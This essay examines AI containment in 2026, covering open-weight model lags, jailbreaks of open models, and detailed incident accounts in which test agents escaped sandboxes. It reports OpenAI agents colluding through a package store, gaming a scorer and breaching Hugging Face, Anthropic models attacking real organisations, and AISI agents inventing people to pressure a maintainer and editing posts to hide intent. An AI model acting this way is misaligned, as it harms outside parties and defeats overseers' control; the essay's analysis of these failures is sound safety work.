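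METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR discloses that the public version omits most of the evidence it found most informative, which Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models.

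Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may overestimate the benefit. But Amdahl's law would also predict a gap between 12 and 2 if AI speeds up some parts of the research far more than others.

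### How Karnofsky's forecast has fared

Karnofsky was right that people can separate working out an action from taking it, but he wrongly expected that connecting the two would be neither easy nor tempting. The first step in connecting them took only a simple loop, and some users turned off approval requests as soon as they could.

In the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing text-generating AI, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because companies were turning it into agents as fast as possible. The evidence since then strengthens that view. In 2026, leading developers build and sell agents by default.

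Another commenter noted that language models had avoided one danger people expected of agents. Warnings had often described a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. A model trained on human writing usually understands that nobody wants a flood. Others replied that such a model could also learn deception from its training data, so it might understand an instruction and still not follow it honestly.

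Karnofsky's defenders can point out that many people still use AI as an adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract and then decides whether to sign it is using a tool in his sense. People remain important even in AI labs. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of its training credited every central idea to people.

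This only partly supports Karnofsky, because an assistant isn't necessarily a tool. A coding agent may carry out hundreds of commands between two human decisions. The person still sets the goal and judges the result, but no longer approves the steps, which Karnofsky wanted people to control.

A better defence is that commercial success doesn't prove necessity. A company may buy an agent because it is cheaper or more convenient, even when a tool could have done the job. Amdahl's law also implies that human approval adds proportionally little delay when the other steps are slow. In high-speed trading, one person's hesitation can lose the whole profit. But in a drug trial where volunteers must take the compound for a year, a day for doctors to examine the dose adds about 0.3 per cent to the total time, however fast the AI is.

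## Does containment work when many people run capable AI?

A company that restricts its AI, for example by giving doctors a day to check each dose it recommends, cannot make its competitors do the same. People in the early debate about boxing usually imagined a single careful project, so they rarely faced this problem. Today several companies train very capable models, hosting companies run many of them for customers, and the customers connect them to their own software. Any of these companies or customers can loosen a restriction that the others wanted to keep.

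*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* points to small groups that connect each new AI to every tool they can find. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue there that if one company confined its AI tightly, an AI from a more reckless developer would control the future instead. The reckless developer would need a very powerful AI for that to happen, so it matters how far the least careful people are behind the leading laboratories, and what they can do with a model once they have it.

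### Why nobody can recall a published model

Most leading companies keep a model's weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet. The company can then watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. People can download the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors, and the copies still work if the developer later deletes the original.

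Some safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that scan questions and answers for dangerous material. Someone with a private copy of the model can run it without them. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

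Users may not need to go that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but The Decoder reports a similar result from a joint British and American government test, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, helped with offensive hacking without objection.

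Further training can also make a published model better at something dangerous. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested for this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, and the result was still less capable than o3, one of its closed models. A test like this helps a developer decide whether to publish, but it covers only the methods known at the time. If someone finds a better method a year later, the developer cannot take the model back.

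Whoever has a model's weights also chooses the software around it, so anyone who downloads a model meant only to give advice can connect it to an email account, a bank account or laboratory equipment.

Open weights make it easier for a careful user to contain their own copy of a model, but this does not contain the other copies. A hospital can run an open-weight model behind an air gap, whereas a closed model normally needs a connection to its developer's computers. AISI counts private hosting among the benefits of open models, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

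The largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them at home. But they can rent the hardware or wait for smaller models to catch up. *Open-weight models*, a page of research by Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed model's performance. An open model can have a short lag and still score below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the strongest closed model by then scored 60.

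Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's figure, from July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks that they had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

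| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't establish a trend, because the tests and models differ. But AISI found a narrower gap than in its 2025 tests, when open models trailed by six to ten months. The gap may be wider than any of these figures on the hardest work. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

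When a company withholds a dangerous ability, the lag is a rough estimate of how long that ability will stay unavailable to the public. If the company first has it in January and the lag is six months, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability in July. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it could write sophisticated exploits without human help. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its own results whether open models would make the same jump. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

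Closed competitors can catch up even faster. AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has ever seen in both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The past lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones may not hold in future, because it depends on what developers choose to publish. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. If other developers did the same with their best models, the lag would grow. A company that gives outsiders no access to a model also prevents competitors from training on the model's answers, which may slow them down.

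### A small risk repeated many times

Suppose each deployment of a capable AI (one organisation's copy, with its own scaffold and safeguards) has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If failures are independent, the chance that none of *n* deployments fails in a year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Deployments | Chance of at least one serious failure in a year | Average number of failures a year |
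|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | About 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | About 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

Each of a hundred deployments would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 to bring the total back down to 1 per cent. Suppose 99 of the organisations manage this, but the last is careless and has a 10 per cent risk. The total is then about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the careless one, so further effort by the other 99 would hardly change it.

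Failures in different deployments are not independent. Every copy of an open-weight model starts with the same weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on many others. Organisations also share scaffolds and hosting companies, and one mistake by a host can expose all of its customers. In the extreme case, a hundred deployments always fail together. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, there is then a 99 per cent chance of no failures that year and a 1 per cent chance of a hundred at once. The average is still one failure a year, but a country can cope with one hospital losing its computers each year much more easily than with a hundred losing them on the same day.

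A failure can also make later ones less likely. After an agent deletes one company's records, other companies may change their settings, and the developer may correct the model. The developer can update a closed model for everyone, but people running an open model get the correction only if they switch to the new version.

Most serious failures would fall far short of catastrophe. An agent might leak patients' data or shut down a factory, and people could disconnect it and restore the system from a backup. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious failure in a million leads to a catastrophe. A hundred deployments would then produce a catastrophe about once in a million years. A million deployments would have 10,000 serious failures a year and about a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe.

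Nobody knows the true fraction, and it surely varies between systems. A small model that sorts invoices could probably never cause mass death, however many companies used it. Only deployments of models capable of causing a catastrophe matter here. If only two or three laboratories have such models, strong boxes there could remove much of the danger from the AI's own actions. But because of the lag, this may hold for only a few months after a dangerous ability first appears.

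### Obedient systems and malicious people

The discussion so far concerns systems that do something their users didn't want. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does exactly what its user wants. Even a perfect box doesn't stop the AI's owner from reading its answers. Gwern notes that people can misuse even a safe, successfully boxed oracle or tool, and misuse was also Karnofsky's main worry about his own proposal.

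Biological weapons are a common example because a small group might be able to use one to kill a very large number of people. Researchers ask how much "uplift" AI gives such a group, meaning how much it adds to what the group could already find on the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment to measure how much AI helps novices with biology in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five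 tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), which is not a significant difference. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, although chance could explain that gap too. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

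Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. But so few people succeeded that the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

Written tests can give a very different impression from the laboratory experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A person who can answer such questions may still contaminate cells in a laboratory. In the laboratory experiment, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

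The null result is reassuring about the summer of 2025 but much less so about late 2026. Participants had no model newer than GPT-5 for more than a few days, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the study. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If a model's general ability is a good predictor of its ability in biology, the results may be a fair guide to what a novice could do with Kimi K2.6. They provide little evidence about stronger models, specialised biological software, or trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a malicious novice would have to obtain.

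### Restricting access to gain time

A developer with a dangerous model can let a few trusted people use it first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave access to people who defend important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI instead restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra and said only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

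Restricting a model's functions is harder to enforce than withholding the model. If the public version has a restricted ability but refuses to use it, a user who gets past the refusal can use that ability. In either case, the company must also stop anyone from stealing the weights, since a thief could publish them.

Restricted access helps only if defenders use the time it gives them well. Finding a flaw protects users only after a programmer writes a fix and they install it, and the fix can also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Defenders who have found thousands of flaws therefore also need to distribute the fixes quickly.

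Other developers may catch up in the meantime. The testing company Vals compared models on hacking tasks in simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Daybreak, which the article describes as OpenAI's most advanced hacking model and available only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent of the tasks, while an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent.

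Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, argues that attackers still adapt faster, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot.

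There is some early evidence about what happens when restriction stops working. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly stands by his view, though nervously, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word. He expects an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry, and notes that an exploit is only one of several things an attacker needs.

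Nothing in that account comes close to a catastrophe, but it covers only a couple of months. Software is also an unusually good case for restricted access, because a company can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to people. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, a six-month delay would help defenders far less than it helps the makers of a web browser.

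## What happened when AI agents were meant to be isolated in 2026?

A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public still has to run it, if only to find out how dangerous it is. In July 2026, during such tests, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI reported that agents in their own tests had also attacked outsiders. OpenAI had another failure on 20 September.

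Something different went wrong in each case. OpenAI's agents got through the barriers it had put up. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet connection, but somebody had left one open by mistake. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and did not foresee how they would use it.

| Tests run by | When | What went wrong | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
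| OpenAI | July | Agents got past the barriers | Hugging Face, other outside accounts, OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic and a partner | From January | A connection stayed open by mistake | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Agents misused access that AISI had allowed | A public code-sharing site and people who use it | AISI's security team |
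| OpenAI | 20 September | An agent got past an internet filter, and the run continued after an alert | An outside chatbot | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. But agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store that they all shared.

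The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May a training task referred an agent to online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. On 12 May another agent that also lacked a file left a note in the store asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through the store, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity.

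On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The activity continued until 4 July, when its volume crashed the store. This time investigators found that agents had taken over the store. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, set up a clean copy and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Incident managers still did not know how much the agents were communicating.

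The repairs worked for about a day. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave each other messages. They also found a different, previously unknown flaw in the store that gave them a route to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work separately. About 1,200 found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

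Many of the agents had been given an impossible task. ExploitGym's makers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These agents looked for a way to cheat, and within four hours they found one that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt (2026). Submitting the flags it produced would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which a program would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to get past it.

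The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts data from AI tests that might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. On 11 July the agents got into the company's own systems. METR counted 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator powers across several.

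By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some private data. They had also used a stranger's account at another company to store files, and broken into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

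OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network, which set off an alert. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. They realised on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet, that the attacker was probably theirs.

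### What the agents wrote during the attack

METR's evidence includes the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Many agents wrote there that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but not its claim that the AI was just completing a task.

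A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. None of them alerted a person, and at most six considered it.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the group. Agents with little time left came under pressure to volunteer. OpenAI's agents worked together despite their separate sandboxes, with coordinators and a division of labour, so a developer who runs many copies this way can't assume that any escape attempts will be separate and mostly weak. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official channel, and it thinks they generalised from that training when they found an unofficial one.

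Agents had inserted faked results in about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, to test whether they could deceive the scorer. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, and the agents showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The finding is still a concern for anyone who plans to judge a boxed system by its logs.

METR's inquiry had serious limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading because there were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to right, since they come largely from the message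 board itself. The findings about motive are less certain because they come from an AI's classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 of which had expressed interest in the scorer.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of data. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

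BTW Media summarises what each model did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and reached passwords and production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's report in July.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one application, then later stopped.

All three exploited basic weaknesses, not newly discovered flaws. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise.

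These models did not need to escape, since nothing was keeping them in. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had been told they were in a simulation, which gave them some reason to treat a real company's website as part of it. The people who set up the test made the mistake, and it was a mundane one, of the kind that happens when two colleagues each assume the other has taken care of something.

The delay in noticing is more worrying. Willison (2026) points out that the earliest of the three incidents took place in April, so it had gone unreported for about three months. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explains in its later assessment that it found this incident in August while gathering records for METR, in a batch that it had wrongly believed had no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic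 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same partner built the tests in which all four incidents occurred.

The first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that runs a hundred thousand tests should expect a few bad runs.

### AISI's 122 runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates the company's own incidents from one at AISI, where the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI wanted to test the models under the conditions a human attacker would have, and to let them download tools. Like the companies, AISI ran the models without the developers' hacking classifiers.

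AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to hack simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

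In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

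On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system to monitor the test itself, and the alert came from its general security monitoring.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had decided when models were weaker that internet access was an acceptable risk, and it says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and OpenAI notes in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood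 that the people they were deceiving were real.

### The alert of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had promised better monitoring. According to a Press Trust of India report that month, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert on 20 September, and a reviewer acknowledged it within minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours.

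Querying a chatbot is trivial compared with breaking into Hugging Face, but this time the response to the alert failed. Monitoring protects nobody unless someone acts on the alerts, and acknowledging an alert only records that someone has seen it. OpenAI had made a similar mistake on 27 June, when its staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let them continue.

Two hours is a long time for agents that work this fast. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main message board. A safer rule would be to pause the run automatically and let a reviewer decide whether to restart it. But false alarms would interrupt expensive training runs, so a company in a race has an obvious reason to let a run continue unless a reviewer stops it.

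The Associated Press reported in the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI disclosed this hours before it paused training its latest models.

### Clever agents or careless tests?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes the July attack as evidence about the agents. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she calls it "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one people get. In its technical report, OpenAI also stresses how capable the agents were. They found flaws in the package store that its maker didn't know about, and when OpenAI closed one route, the agents soon found another. OpenAI concludes that developers should never assume that any single barrier is fully robust.

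Other people put more weight on how badly the tests were set up. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and let them all share a store that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The safeguards were also off during the tests. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. That experiment is preliminary and OpenAI's own, but so large a drop would be hard to explain if the agents had been set on escaping whatever the conditions.

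The second reading is clearly better for the Anthropic and AISI incidents, at least as an account of how the agents got out. One group of agents had an open connection and the other had permission, so neither case is evidence that agents can defeat a barrier.

The July attack required both capable agents and a shared, connected store. Weaker agents would probably have stayed in the same sandboxes, and without the store, the same agents would have lacked the route they used. People who blame the test design are right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with ordinary precautions. But developers have to switch off a model's safeguards at some point to learn how dangerous it is, and the box is then the main protection for everyone else. The agents in July were running without the safeguards that would have stopped them, so containment depended mainly on the box.

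It is also little comfort that the agents were only chasing a test score, because the system in Babcock and colleagues' Super Mario example gets out of its container by chasing a score too. OpenAI found that its training had encouraged its agents to look for ways out. In some tasks the model was rewarded for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and it did so more often as training went on. OpenAI noticed this trend only when it looked back after the attack. CyberScoop reports that the company now regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

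These cases refute an assumption in the old argument for boxing, that anyone who builds a dangerous system will reliably isolate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have as much money and expertise for this work as anyone, and all three specialise in judging what these models can do. They still left connections open, kept relying on old risk judgements, and saw alerts without stopping the runs, so less careful developers are unlikely to do better.

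None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, people regained control each time, and the worst losses were private data and the work of rebuilding computer systems. This was partly because the agents had such limited goals. One of the main coordinators seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once others reported no link between the company's computers and the test. METR's remit did not cover whether the same agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so the modest harm is weak evidence about a system with more dangerous goals.

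The cases also provide very little evidence about a rigorous air gap, because none of these systems was behind one. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through the package store, which did. With a real air gap, OpenAI would have copied the necessary software onto the machines beforehand and left them unconnected. Nothing the agents did in July suggests that they could have crossed such a gap, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards working offline. But the agents could still have found one another on the machines inside the gap and tampered with the records that people would later read.

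## What does isolating AI during training and testing achieve?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access and run most of its tests that way too. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links OpenAI's decision to the year's series of incidents. Both companies had returned to a form of boxing, but only for the period before a model's release.

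### What Anthropic found

After its hacking tests reached real companies, Anthropic began searching the records of other tests in which its models could use the web. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several cases from that search. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a scientific analysis tool hosted by a university, then found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which was marked as spam and went no further. Other models obtained public records without paying the fee, or got round the limits on their web tools.

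Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported earlier. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the behaviour also appeared in the company's internal use of Claude, so isolating the tests doesn't address all of it.

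Submitting a form takes no special ability. A rule that isolated only the most capable models would have missed Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic says it will keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. Blocking previously unseen behaviour would be better evidence, because the engineers already knew about these cases. Anthropic is also removing or repairing training tasks that reward models for getting round restrictions. This may do more good in the long run, because customers will use the models this training produces.

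### How an offline world works

An agent in training needs somewhere to act. OpenAI uses sandboxes for this, and what it calls its "offline world" gives them an imitation of the web. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* and Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describe the main parts, which work together roughly as follows:

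1. OpenAI stores copies of a vast number of web pages and builds a search index of them.
2. When the model searches for something, the software looks in this index instead of a public search engine, and returns stored pages.
3. The model can open the pages in a browser, use applications and write code. It can also post to a simulated message board and work with other approved agents.
4. Filters block traffic to unapproved addresses, and a monitoring system should stop the run if it detects dangerous activity.

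In isolation, an agent learning to organise a drug trial could read a saved copy of a hospital's web page and send a request to an imitation booking system. If it booked a bed for an invented patient or sent the police a false tip, no real hospital or police force would be affected.

Stored pages also make tests easier to repeat, as Babcock and colleagues wanted, because a developer can reset an offline environment after each run. The live web changes every day, and agents leave traces on it. PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a set of notes on an Anthropic article, mentions that some commercial sites turned agents' search queries into permanent web addresses, leaving a trail of earlier attempts at the test.

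Diario TI reports that OpenAI's offline world keeps some connections to outside networks, which staff need to run and monitor experiments, so it is not an air gap. It has also failed once. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), indicates that the offline world existed before 20 September, when an agent used a configuration mistake to get out of it. According to Diario TI, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and looked elsewhere when its search tool returned nothing useful. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff cancelled it by hand.

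Any stored copy of the web will have gaps, and an agent that needs a missing page has a reason to look for a way out of its isolated environment. OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly in July when they faced impossible tasks. Developers can reduce the problem by checking that the stored pages contain an answer before setting the question.

Cutting off the internet helps most where testers had allowed access, as AISI had in July and Anthropic had in its web tests. It helps less with OpenAI's two escapes and Anthropic's accidents with its testing partner, because those agents were already supposed to be offline, but nobody had made sure that the network enforced that rule.

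### What isolation costs

Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2026) reports that Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline. This is probably partly because it's hard to predict which pages an agent will need. An agent researching a rare side effect might follow a footnote to a Portuguese thesis, then need a table from a regulator's database, and nobody would have known to store either.

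Services that respond to the agent are even harder to imitate. A real hospital might answer a booking request with a question about insurance, or its website might fail halfway through. Engineers have to write such responses in advance or have another AI model generate them as needed. If the imitation is poor, the agent may do worse on the real web. An agent that has filled in thousands of forms with no real effect could also come to treat a real form as equally harmless. No published experiment on these offline worlds has settled how large this effect is, but Anthropic's models did attack real companies after being told that they were in a simulation.

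Anthropic has stopped running some public tests and moved others offline. When a company stops running a public test, outsiders lose a way to compare its models with other companies'.
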